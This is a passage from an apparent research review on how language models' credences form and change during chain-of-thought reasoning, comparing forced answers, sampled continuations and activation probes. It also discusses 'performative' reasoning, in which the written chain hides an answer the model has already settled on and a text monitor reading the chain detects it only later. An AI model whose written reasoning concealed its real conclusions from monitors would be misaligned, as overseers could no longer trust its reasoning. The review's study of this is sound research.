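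### Credences after different lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder ran the branching experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and the much more capable DeepSeek V3.2. With five prefixes per case and five credences per prefix, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was typically around 0.5. Copies of a model gave more similar credences when they had read the same reasoning than when they had reasoned separately about the same facts.

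At that level, only half of a single report's variance around the case average is due to the prefix, so one report is a rough measure of where a line of reasoning leads. Averaging five reports raises the prefix's share to about 83%. This is compatible with the earlier finding that one report retains over 90% of the latent belief's predictive power in the best models. That finding is about distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, which is much easier than distinguishing two lines of reasoning about the same patient.

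The ICC does not measure the distance between prefixes in percentage points, and Smolin and Wilder illustrate six cases but do not report the typical distance. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's credences is 20 points across patients' averages and 6 points across repeated runs on one patient. With an ICC of 0.5, two randomly chosen prefixes on the same patient would typically differ by about 6 points, which could change a screening decision for someone near the threshold. But the choice of prefix would account for only about 4% of the variance across all patients and runs, and the model would look highly consistent in the main analysis.

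Using the stated probability alone is also riskier for Gemma 3 12B than for DeepSeek V3.2, because weaker models' stated probabilities are worse summaries of their latent beliefs. Random error in the stated probabilities would increase the spread within prefixes and lower the ICC. But if something in a prefix affected only how the model expresses a probability, all five copies would have the same error, which would raise the ICC. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a difference in ICC between the two models reflects a difference in how much reasoning affects their credences.

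### Do beliefs "evolve" during deliberation?

Smolin and Wilder conclude that models' beliefs "evolve meaningfully over the course of deliberation". Part of this follows from the design. All five chains on a case start from the same text and weights, so the model would have stated the same credence at the start of each. The five chains have different average credences, so at least some of them must have changed that starting credence.

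The researchers did not measure the model's credence before the reasoning, so the experiment does not show which way the chains moved it or whether they all shifted it by some common amount. It also does not show whether the credences diverged gradually over the course of the reasoning or at the first sentence, because the researchers branched at only one point, after a complete piece of reasoning.

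Each branch reasons again before it gives a number, so the ICC measures how much of the first round's influence remains after a second round of reasoning. If the second round regularly brought in new considerations, the first would have had more influence on a credence stated right after it. If the second round mostly repeated the first, it would have changed little. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that requires an immediate number would distinguish these possibilities.

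Differences between prefixes are a sign of incomplete reasoning. Every chain on a case has the same facts available, and a reasoner with unlimited time would extract everything relevant from them and arrive at the same credence each time. In practice, one chain may give weight to a patient's age and another to his normal blood pressure. The credences would cluster in the same way if each chain had drifted toward whatever it happened to mention first, so the clustering doesn't show the improvement that the word "evolve" suggests. Smolin and Wilder know the true answer in every case, so they could check whether chains that moved further from the group also moved closer to the truth, but they report no accuracy figures for the branches.

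Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 were well behind the best models by September 2026. In the main analysis, stronger models behaved more coherently across separate chains, so their credences might vary by fewer percentage points from one prefix to another. Their ICC could still be higher or lower, because the variance within prefixes might shrink too.

### Predicting decisions from another line of reasoning

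The second branching experiment extends the result from reported probabilities to decisions. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 prefixes for each of the 30 cases and asked each of the 16 questions once per prefix, each on a separate copy of the prefix. They kept the parameters from the main analysis, inferred the latent belief from the three probability reports, and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then predicted the reports from the decisions.

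The researchers compared how well an observer could predict decisions using reports from the same prefix and using reports from a different prefix on the same case. They chose the different prefix at random and repeated this choice 1,000 times. The observer still made useful predictions with a different prefix, but using the same prefix generally improved them, "sometimes substantially".

Smolin and Wilder interpret the success with a different prefix as a sign that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. However, the concordance index makes this success easier to achieve, because it may mostly compare different patients. If all 600 prefixes in a domain enter one ranking, they form 179,700 pairs, and only 5,700 of these, about 3%, compare two prefixes on the same case. An observer can often rank the other 97% correctly without knowing anything about the model, for example by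 placing a 70-year-old with diabetes above a healthy 25-year-old. Any competent forecaster's reports would therefore predict the decisions to some extent. To measure how much the shared weights contribute, a researcher could infer the latent belief from a different model's reports on the same cases and see how much worse the predictions become.

The improvement from using the same prefix is stronger evidence, because the two conditions use the same cases, weights and questions and differ only in whether the reports and the decisions follow the same reasoning. The prefix must therefore affect something that the reports and the decisions have in common. The improvement also partly addresses the worry about stated probabilities in weaker models, because a quirk in how a prefix makes a model write numbers would not help predict its bets.

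### Does the belief belong to the model or to the instance?

If two copies of a model give probabilities of 30% and 60% for the same patient, it is unclear what "the model's belief" refers to. Philosophers have discussed the more general problem of which of a language model's many outputs to attribute to the same mind, if there is one.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He sees these agents as virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he gives three reasons for not identifying them with the model. A model is an abstract mathematical function that might never run on any computer. It doesn't change during a conversation, while what the user is talking to does.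 It also behaves too differently across contexts for any single description to fit.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take a similar view of models from an interpretationist standpoint. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their position, the task is to find entities whose behavior follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that models are not such entities.

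Smolin and Wilder's main analysis and Goldstein and Lederman's conclusion can both be right, because they cover different ranges of behavior. In Smolin and Wilder's analysis, one number per case predicted a strong model's answers across 16 separate conversations, all of which used ordinary requests about a single well-defined claim. Goldstein and Lederman's conclusion concerns everything a model does, including what it writes when a user asks it to play a villain. A model might be predictable enough to have a belief about one patient's kidneys and still be too inconsistent to have a general set of beliefs and desires.

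In the branching experiments, evidence from a different prefix helps predict a model's decisions, but less well than evidence from the same prefix, as Smolin and Wilder expected. This gives an interpretationist reason to distinguish between instances of the model while still treating the model as relevant. Which level is more useful depends on the purpose. An observer who wants to predict what a model will say about a patient in a new conversation should average over many chains, but to predict its next decision in a conversation already under way, the observer should give more weight to what the model has said in that conversation.

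One instance of a model can hold a credence of 30% while another holds 60%, and neither has information from the other that would lead it to reconsider. A difference in credence does not by itself establish that there are two believers, since a person can also move from 30% to 60%, but that person abandons the first figure. Someone who attributes the belief to the model has to say that it believes both figures, or that its real belief is an average that perhaps no instance states.

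Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, a stronger candidate than the model, the hardware or the thread. Their reason is that the network computes and stores vectors for each token that later steps can retrieve, so information passes forward in a much richer form than the words alone. In one example, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have the words but would build its own internal states from them, and it might settle on "habit" instead.

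When a service switches models mid-conversation, the thread continues, but Beckmann and Butlin, unlike Chalmers, count two successive minds.

| Who holds the belief? | Two separate chains on one patient | One conversation that switches models |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer with two credences | Two believers |
| The thread | Two believers | One believer |
| The virtual instance | Two believers | Two believers |

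The branching experiments support the two lower rows over the first but don't distinguish between them, because the same weights produced every prefix and every answer. Having a second model continue the first model's prefixes could separate them. If the second model's credences clustered by prefix just as tightly, the text alone would be enough to transfer the belief to another model.

Forking also produces a situation that neither view was designed for. When a service moves a conversation to another server, it usually rebuilds the stored vectors by running the same model over the transcript. The result is almost identical to the original, and Beckmann and Butlin say it could be regarded as either a new instance or the old one continuing. A branching experiment rebuilds the vectors five times from a single prefix. The copies start with practically the same internal states, then reason separately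 and report different credences. If the old instance continues in one copy, there is equal reason to say it continues in all five, even though they disagree.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that personas, which are stable and recognizable characters such as the helpful assistant a model plays by default, could help to mark the boundaries of a mind. On their model-persona view, the candidate for a mind is the model insofar as it plays one persona, even across conversations. The prompts in the branching experiments presumably left the default assistant in place, and the credences still depended on the prefix. So if the believer were the model in its assistant persona, it too would hold several credences about the same patient at once. A larger experiment could sample several prefixes under each of several personas and estimate how much of the variance in credence is due to persona and how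 much to prefix. If persona explained much more of the variance, it would be the better unit for predicting what a model believes.

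## Do different ways of reading a belief at the same point agree?

Forced reports, continuation distributions and probes usually agree near the end of a chain of thought but often disagree near the beginning. Much of the disagreement comes from forced reports, because a model that has to answer at once skips the reasoning it would have written next, and the request itself can alter the answer. Smolin and Wilder's experiments could not show these effects because each branch reasoned again before stating a probability.

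### The origin of forced answers

Forced answering began as a test of whether written reasoning matters. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences.

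The researchers cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence. At each cut, they added a user message asking for the "single, most likely answer" and read the probabilities of the answer letters. They asked the same question after the complete chain, so the wording was the same in every comparison.

The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and two sets of school science questions. How often the answer changed had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

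Lanham and colleagues argued that if further sentences no longer change the answer, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing them. When a model interrupted early gives the same answer as it does at the end, that answer was already available, but a different answer has two possible explanations. The model may have had no settled answer, or it may have been reliably heading toward one but unable to finish the work when interrupted. On AQuA, early answers rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences, as either explanation would predict for problems that end in a calculation.

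Researchers have since adapted the method to reasoning models, which write their chains in a separate block. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) closes that block after each step, much as Scalena and colleagues do, and samples an answer.

### Three readings on small models

An early experiment took all three readings at the same points in the same chains. It used five Qwen1.5 models, which Alibaba released in 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are old and small, and none had the reinforcement learning that trains newer models to write long chains, so the results may not apply to current systems.

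The questions were arithmetic problems with three options, such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying by 100 and dividing by 50. Without a chain, the models scored between 34% and 49%, where guessing would score 33%. With a chain, all but the smallest scored between 79% and 88%. The researcher had each model write one chain per question at temperature 0 and then took these readings along it:

- **Continuations.** From the end of each sentence, the model wrote 10 new continuations at temperature 0.7.
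- **Forced answers.** The researcher added "... The answer is" to the partial chain and read the probabilities of the three options. The prompt also contained a few worked examples in the same format.
- **Probes.** A linear classifier tried to predict the chain's final answer from the activations at a single token in a middle layer.

When the original chain was correct, almost all continuations from any point were correct too, except in the 0.5B model. When it was wrong, the larger models' continuations from early points still reached the right answer fairly often, but those from later points usually didn't. A mistake partway through the chain would explain this, because only continuations that start before the mistake can avoid it.

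Forced answers, by contrast, were barely better even 60 to 80% of the way through a chain than at the start. The probes gave the options nearly equal probability for most of the chain. Near the end they gave the correct option more than 90%, but by then the chain usually contained the calculated number. The researcher had removed the answer letter, but the probe could still match the number to its option.

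The continuations therefore agreed with the final answer long before either of the other readings did. This doesn't prove that the model had the answer in some hidden form, because a model that can reliably add, multiply and divide in writing will reach 120 from any point in the chain, even the beginning, without having computed it there. The continuations measure how predictable the outcome is to someone who can run the model many times. They set an upper limit on how well the model itself could anticipate its answer, and in this experiment the model seemed to anticipate very little.

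The probes may also have missed information that was there, since single-token probes performed near chance for Boppana and colleagues too.

### A false signal from answer letters

The researcher then trained probes to predict the forced answers instead of the final ones. If a model changes its answer partway through a chain, the final answer is the wrong label for its earlier activations, and a forced answer might be a better label.

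The new probes' promising results came from the model's bias toward certain answer letters. These probes predicted their targets better than the old ones, and their outputs formed two separate groups that merged abruptly partway through the chain, which looked like the model settling on an answer. But without a chain, the 0.5B model chose C on 74% of questions and B on the rest. When the researcher forced answers partway through, the favored letter sometimes depended on how many sentences the chain contained.

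Suppose a model tends to say C after the first sentence and B after the second, whatever the question. If each happens 80% of the time, a probe can predict the forced answer with 80% accuracy by detecting which sentence the model is on, without any information about the problem. Both groups in the probe's output appeared during the first sentence of the chain. When the researcher resampled the training data to remove the letter bias, the pattern largely disappeared, and the new probes performed much like the original ones.

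Anyone who trains probes on forced answers should therefore balance the answer letters at each position in the chain, as well as overall. Shuffling the options for each question would also help, although it wouldn't remove a model's bias toward a particular letter, such as C.

### The same gap in newer reasoning models

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared continuations with forced answers on Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They cut each chain at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each point they sampled eight continuations and forced one answer by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a box for the model to fill. The table gives accuracy at the 10% cut on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

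| Model | Questions | Continuations | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | MATH-500 | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MATH-500 | 92% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 82% | 19% |

By 70% of the way through the chain, the gap had shrunk to less than five percentage points.

Some forced answers stopped partway through the calculation. When Qwen3-32B was asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, all eight continuations reached the correct answer of −50, but the forced answer was 50. The forced answer lacked the minus sign until 80% of the chain was available. Another problem defined f(x) = 2^x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is the result of applying f twice instead of four times. Other errors were harder to interpret. Among 208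 problems where the continuations succeeded and the forced answer failed, 59% of the forced answers were one or two characters that Wang and Zhu class as random output.

The 19% score is also suspiciously low. If the science questions kept their usual four options, guessing would score 25%, so some of these failures probably come from how the model was made to answer.

Wang and Zhu relate the gap to the distance between two distributions of answers, one from free continuations and one from forced answers:

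accuracy of continuations − accuracy of forced answers ≤ d(free, forced)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. The correct answer is one such set, so the inequality always holds. A gap of 41 points means that d is at least 0.41 on average, but the inequality doesn't show what causes the difference. Wang and Zhu attribute it to the words they added, but the continuations also had thousands of extra tokens in which to solve the problem.

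On MATH-500, answers from eight chains started from scratch were only 1.4 points less accurate than answers from eight continuations of the first tenth of a chain. This counts against the claim in Wang and Zhu's title that models "know the answer before they can say it", which would require the prefix to contain something close to a solution. Most of the information the continuations needed was in the question. This would also explain why replacing 30% of the prefix with random words lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, which Wang and Zhu take as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded.

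On GPQA-Diamond, starting from scratch was 14 to 20 points worse, which suggests that the prefix contributed much more. But in that result, a vote among eight complete chains appears to be less accurate than a single complete chain in the same paper, which needs an explanation.

The readings can also agree well before the end of the chain. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled four fresh continuations from each of 379 points partway through a chain. All four kept the model's current answer at 348 points, and at least two lost it at 13. Boppana and colleagues found that when a probe and a forced answer disagreed early in a chain on general-knowledge questions, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1 and the probe was right more often for gpt-oss.

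### Steps whose value appears only later

*Thought Anchors* objects that answers forced before a necessary but late step will be poor. The same problem affects judging which steps matter. If the late step is a calculation, answers forced before it will be wrong even after the model has chosen the correct method. Judging steps by how much they improve the forced answers therefore attributes all of the improvement to the calculation and none to the choice of method that led to it.

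Suppose a model chooses a method in sentence 5 and finishes the necessary calculation in sentence 30. The choice raises the share of continuations that end correctly from 40% to 90%. Forced answers are right 10% of the time until sentence 30 and 90% afterward. Sentence 5 therefore seems important when judged by continuations, while sentence 30 does when judged by forced answers.

Bogdan and colleagues found a real case where continuations showed that a sentence was important and forced answers did not. They asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert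 the number to decimal. The model only finished the conversion around sentence 32, when it reached 419,430, and it derived 19 from that by sentence 41.

The two methods also showed the largest changes at different kinds of sentence across the 20 solutions in the study. Calculations produced the largest changes with 100 forced answers before and after each sentence, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work produced the largest changes with 100 continuations. The sample was small and selective, since the researchers chose 10 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence would have less to change on easier problems.

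By this argument, the forced answer fails only as a forecast of the model's final answer. It still correctly measures the risk of interrupting the model, since a user who did so after sentence 13 would probably have received a wrong answer.

### Using forced answers to find turning points

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests whether forced answers can at least locate the places where the forecast changes. The aim is to choose where to fork a chain during reinforcement learning. In this training, a model is rewarded for correct solutions, but a single reward for a long solution doesn't show which steps helped. Forking the chain at a step and comparing how the branches end gives information about that step. Each fork takes a lot of compute, so developers want to fork where the outcome is still undecided.

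The method, called belief-shift branching, chooses the place in four steps:

1. Stop at a line break in a finished chain and add a short cue such as "So the final answer is".
2. Record the 20 most likely next tokens and their probabilities.
3. Do the same at the next line break and measure how much the probabilities changed.
4. Fork just before the stretch of text with the largest change, so that the new branches rewrite that stretch.

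The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities at the two line breaks and m is their average, then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

JS divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no answers in common. For example, if a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at one line break and 0.3 and 0.7 at the next, JS is about 0.13. The paper proves that the forced probability of the correct answer cannot change by more than √(2 × JS) between the two points. In this example the limit is 0.51 and the actual change is 0.50. A JS near zero therefore rules out a large change in the forced answer, but the bound does not apply to the answer the model would reach if it kept reasoning.

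To measure how well each method finds the turning points in a chain, the researchers sampled 16 completions from each of up to 128 line breaks per chain. The share of correct completions estimates the prefix's "true value", the probability that the model will finish correctly from there. They did this for four models, with one chain per problem, and excluded chains whose value never changed. For each method, they kept the 10 line breaks it ranked highest, drew straight lines between the true values at those points, and added up the errors at all the other line breaks. The total error is small if the method picked the turning points.

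On recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, placing points at random left an average error of 4.168, and the best possible placement left 2.874. Using forced answers to place the points reduced the error to 4.071, about 7% of the possible reduction. On GPQA-Diamond, forced answers achieved about 9%. A direction in the model's activations, fitted to detect changes in confidence, did somewhat better on AIME, with an error of 3.999, or about 13% of the possible reduction. These percentages slightly understate the agreement, because the best possible placement also fits random noise in the 16-completion estimates, which no method could predict.

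That noise matters for the paper's main illustration, a 67,000-character solution to an AIME geometry problem. All ten forks chosen from forced answers fall in the first 26% of the chain. In that stretch, the model repeatedly sets up a calculation, gets it wrong and repairs it, and the estimated value swings between 0.62 and 1.00. Token entropy, a rival method that picks points where the model is uncertain about the next word, placed six of its ten forks in the final quarter, where every completion was correct, so a fork could not teach the model anything.

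The swings may be mostly noise. The values listed on either side of the ten forks average 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the true value had been 0.82 throughout, estimates from 16 completions would still have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The paper also adds up the changes in value across the ten forks and gets 1.56, against 0.44 for entropy. If the true value stayed at 0.82, noise alone would produce a total of about 1.1. The forced answers clearly picked out the part of the chain where the outcome was undecided, but this example is weak evidence that they found the particular steps that changed the outcome.

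Forced answers may be good enough for training if they locate the part of the chain where the model is undecided. In a small check on one trained model, 55% of branches ended with a different answer from the original chain when the forced answer had changed a lot, compared with 24% when it had changed little. On mathematics, one of the two training methods that used belief shifts gave the best overall accuracy for all three models tested. A badly placed fork wastes some computation, but the reward still depends on how the branches end. If a researcher instead uses the forced answer to measure belief, any error in the forced answer becomes an error in the measurement.

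### How asking changes the answer

A forced report requires the researcher to add text, and the answer depends partly on what is added.

**The model may never have been stopped mid-reasoning in training.** Reasoning models normally finish their chains when their work is complete, so a marker that ends the reasoning in the middle of a calculation puts them in an unfamiliar situation. *VERS* (2026) compares different ways of stopping from the same text. The researchers asked a model for its current answer at every paragraph break until four answers in a row agreed. That answer was correct on 39.5% of 387 questions. Closing the reasoning block at that point and letting the model write its reply gave a correct answer on 49.4%, and letting it continue reasoning gave one on about 53%. Part of the 10-point difference between the two ways of stopping may come from working that the model included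 in its reply.

**The wording of the request affects the answer, especially early in the chain.** Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, used two wordings to ask for an answer at the same points in 652 mathematics solutions by two small reasoning models. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was clearly better, since their overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, both wordings should usually have produced it. Many early forced answers therefore seem to be placeholders that the model gives because it has to answer.

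Asking repeatedly does not solve the problem. In one chain, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it worked out the correct answer, 46. Another placeholder lasted for 27 consecutive requests. Each request includes all the text from the previous one, so the repeated answers are not independent in the way that separate branches are. Mo and colleagues examined 134 cases in which a model's answers agreed but were wrong. They judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in only 24.6% of these cases, that it had not settled on any answer in 56.7%, and that the format of the request had produced the error in 18.7%.

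The probability of a forced answer can be more useful than the answer alone. Mo and colleagues tested a method called DEER, which asks for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model gives it a high enough probability. DEER shortened the chains by 28% while lowering accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. None of the 3,520 stopping rules based on repeated agreement performed nearly as well.

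**The model may copy a leaning that is already in the text.** After a chain has stated a tentative answer, repeating it is the easiest way to complete "the final answer is". In the binary-digits problem, the chain proposed 20 before it began the conversion that led to 19, so an answer forced in between might just have repeated 20. Copying makes the forced report look more settled than the reasoning is. It can also affect stated credences and probes, which picked up the calculated number from the chain in the arithmetic experiment. To check for copying, a researcher can compare readings just before and just after the sentence that states the leaning. If the forced report jumps there and the continuations barely move, the sentence probably changed what was easy to repeat more than it changed where the reasoning was going.

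Continuations avoid the added cue, but they don't measure a momentary belief any more directly, because they include everything the model would work out later. Two prefixes with very different contents can have the same continuation distribution if the model eventually corrects the worse one.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable reading | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model answer if interrupted now? | Forced report, with its probability | Ask in at least two wordings |
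| Where will the reasoning probably end? | Continuation distribution | Compare with continuations from the question alone |
| Which step changed the likely outcome? | Continuations from before and after the step | Allow for sampling noise in both |
| Do the activations already indicate the eventual answer? | Probe | Balance the answers at every position in the chain |
| Does the present credence match the average later credence? | Immediate numerical report and completed continuations | Use the same wording for both |

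The last question is the one most affected by the act of asking the model for its belief. In the dock strike example, the gap between the forced 0.5 and the later average of 0.7 could come from a flaw in the reasoning, or from the abrupt request pulling the first number toward an uninformative 0.5. Before attributing the gap to the reasoning, a researcher should check that it persists when the request is worded differently and when it comes at a more natural stopping point, such as the end of a conversational turn.

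Sampling continuations at every point will often take too much compute. Sixteen continuations at each of 128 points come to 2,048 per chain, whereas a forced answer needs only about ten extra tokens at each point. A reasonable compromise is to force answers throughout the chain and sample continuations where those answers change sharply. Researchers should also sample continuations at a few evenly spaced points, because a good plan can change the likely outcome long before it changes the forced answer.

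## When during the reasoning does the model settle on an answer?

On easy recall questions, a reasoning model has often settled on its answer before it writes anything. On harder questions it usually settles partway through the chain of thought, and much of the change can happen within one sentence. In some chains, the model switches answers several times. The timing depends on the model, the task, and what a researcher counts as settled.

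### Four definitions, four different answers

Suppose a model writes an eight-sentence chain of thought on a multiple-choice question and eventually chooses option D. A researcher forces the model to answer before the first sentence and after each sentence.

| Sentences in the prefix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | C | D | D | B | D | D | D |
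| Probability of D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Scalena and colleagues look for the largest single rise in confidence, which is at sentence 3 here. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses the last change of answer, so by that measure the model settles at sentence 6. The paper also smooths the series by ignoring any new answer until it has lasted several steps. With a minimum of two steps, the smoothed answer becomes D at sentence 4 and the brief switch to B disappears. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes a measure based on the point after which the probability of the final choice stays above 0.8, which is sentence 7.

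*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also requires every later forced answer to be correct, so this chain never commits if D is wrong.

The model may settle on an answer before a reader could tell. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures the lead, which is positive if the model's preference among the possible answers stabilizes before any answer appears in the text. If the example chain first names D in sentence 7 and the researcher treats the last change of answer as the point where the model settles, the lead is one sentence.

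### Settled before the reasoning begins

Boppana and colleagues found many chains of this kind when DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's probability for its final answer barely changed.

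Boppana and colleagues compared the probes and forced answers with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the partial chain. The monitor either names the option that the chain has settled on or replies "N/A". On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning for both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but the text does not reveal it.

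On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model. Even when the difference is near zero, one method could still be more accurate than the other by a constant amount throughout the chain.

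Part of the gap on MMLU exists because the probe always gives its best guess, whereas the monitor may decline to answer. The researchers allowed this so that the monitor would not solve the question itself. If a chain has listed the decisive facts but not yet named an option, the probe can guess correctly, while the monitor will probably reply "N/A".

Other experiments also found that reasoning left some answers unchanged. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that Gemma-2 9B often settles on an answer before its chain of thought begins. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of queries, averaged over several kinds of task, including choosing a software tool from a fixed list, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the smoothed series contained a change. An earlier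 paper, *Chain-of-Probe* (2025), found that reasoning was often unnecessary on tasks that take few steps.

Training also affects how often a model's answer changes during reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of model on "soft" reasoning problems, such as commonsense questions and law-school admission test questions. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests. Reasoning models have also had reinforcement learning that encourages long chains, and distilled models learn by imitating chains that a stronger reasoning model wrote. The final answer differed from the answer before reasoning in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for distilled models.

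The distilled models started out more uncertain, which may explain the high figure. They may have needed the chain to work out an answer. But they had also learned to answer after a long chain, so some of their immediate answers may have been placeholders like those Mo and colleagues found.

A model whose answer never changes may still have used its reasoning, by considering an alternative and rejecting it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found signs of this in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose probabilities shifted noticeably during the chain even when its answer stayed the same. Qwen3-32B's probabilities often stayed flat, except on GPQA.

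Larger models tended to settle earlier. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU analysis on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy was high almost immediately for the full 671-billion-parameter model, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter version it started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. The larger model probably stores more of the facts, so it needs reasoning for fewer of the questions.

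### One sudden jump

Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i. They located it in chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, even one that climbs in nearly equal steps, so finding a boundary does not show a jump. Comparing the largest rise with the second largest in the same chain gives better evidence. In half of 3,119 mathematics chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was at least 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence also clustered near two levels, its value without any reasoning and its value after the full chain, whereas a steady climb would have left many values in between. These results show that jumps were typical for this model on this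 set of problems.

The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. The choice of chains could explain much of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues excluded chains if the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes most of the cases in which a model had settled on an answer from the start, which are the cases that made MMLU look so different from GPQA-Diamond.

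The boundary is also based on forced answers, which often improve only when the model finishes a calculation. A boundary based on continuations would probably come earlier in many mathematics chains, as it would in the binary-digits problem.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether text after the boundary still affects the answer by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction, then forcing an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary. In the other, they cut the chain at the boundary and changed numbers before it.

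| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. But the answer changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong, which is a lot for text described as having "little to no impact". This may be because the later text repeats the answer, so altering it gives the model a wrong number to copy. Altering the later text could then change the answer even if that text had contributed nothing to the original answer.

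Researchers had already found sudden jumps at the level of single tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied GPT-3.5 on seven tasks using continuations:

1. Generate one chain by always taking the most likely token.
2. At each position, list the other tokens that the model could plausibly have written there.
3. Sample a batch of continuations from each of these tokens and record the final answers.
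4. Average the results, weighting each token by its probability. This gives the distribution of answers at that position.
5. Measure how far this distribution has moved from the one at the start, and fit a statistical model that looks for abrupt changes in the series.

On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token. The distribution of answers then collapsed onto the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some tokens that changed the outcome were dates or other words obviously relevant to the answer, but others were punctuation marks or spaces.

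A jump of this kind can occur when randomly sampling a token resolves uncertainty that was already there, without any new insight. In one of their examples, a model asked for the British head of state first writes the current year. Suppose it writes 2024 with probability 0.7, after which 95% of continuations name King Charles, and 2021 with probability 0.3, after which 5% do. Before the year appears, the share for King Charles is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If the model happens to write 2021, the share falls to 0.05 in one token.

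Sampling too few continuations can make a flat series look as if it moves. *Forking Fast* (2026) tests versions of the method that need less computation. It reports that as the number of continuations grows, the distribution becomes smoother at almost every position, while the large changes at forking points remain. This is good evidence that the jumps are not just sampling noise. Sampling only every few tokens or sentences reduces computation, but a drift between two widely spaced measurements then looks the same as a jump.

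### Gradual drift, or many jumps averaged together?

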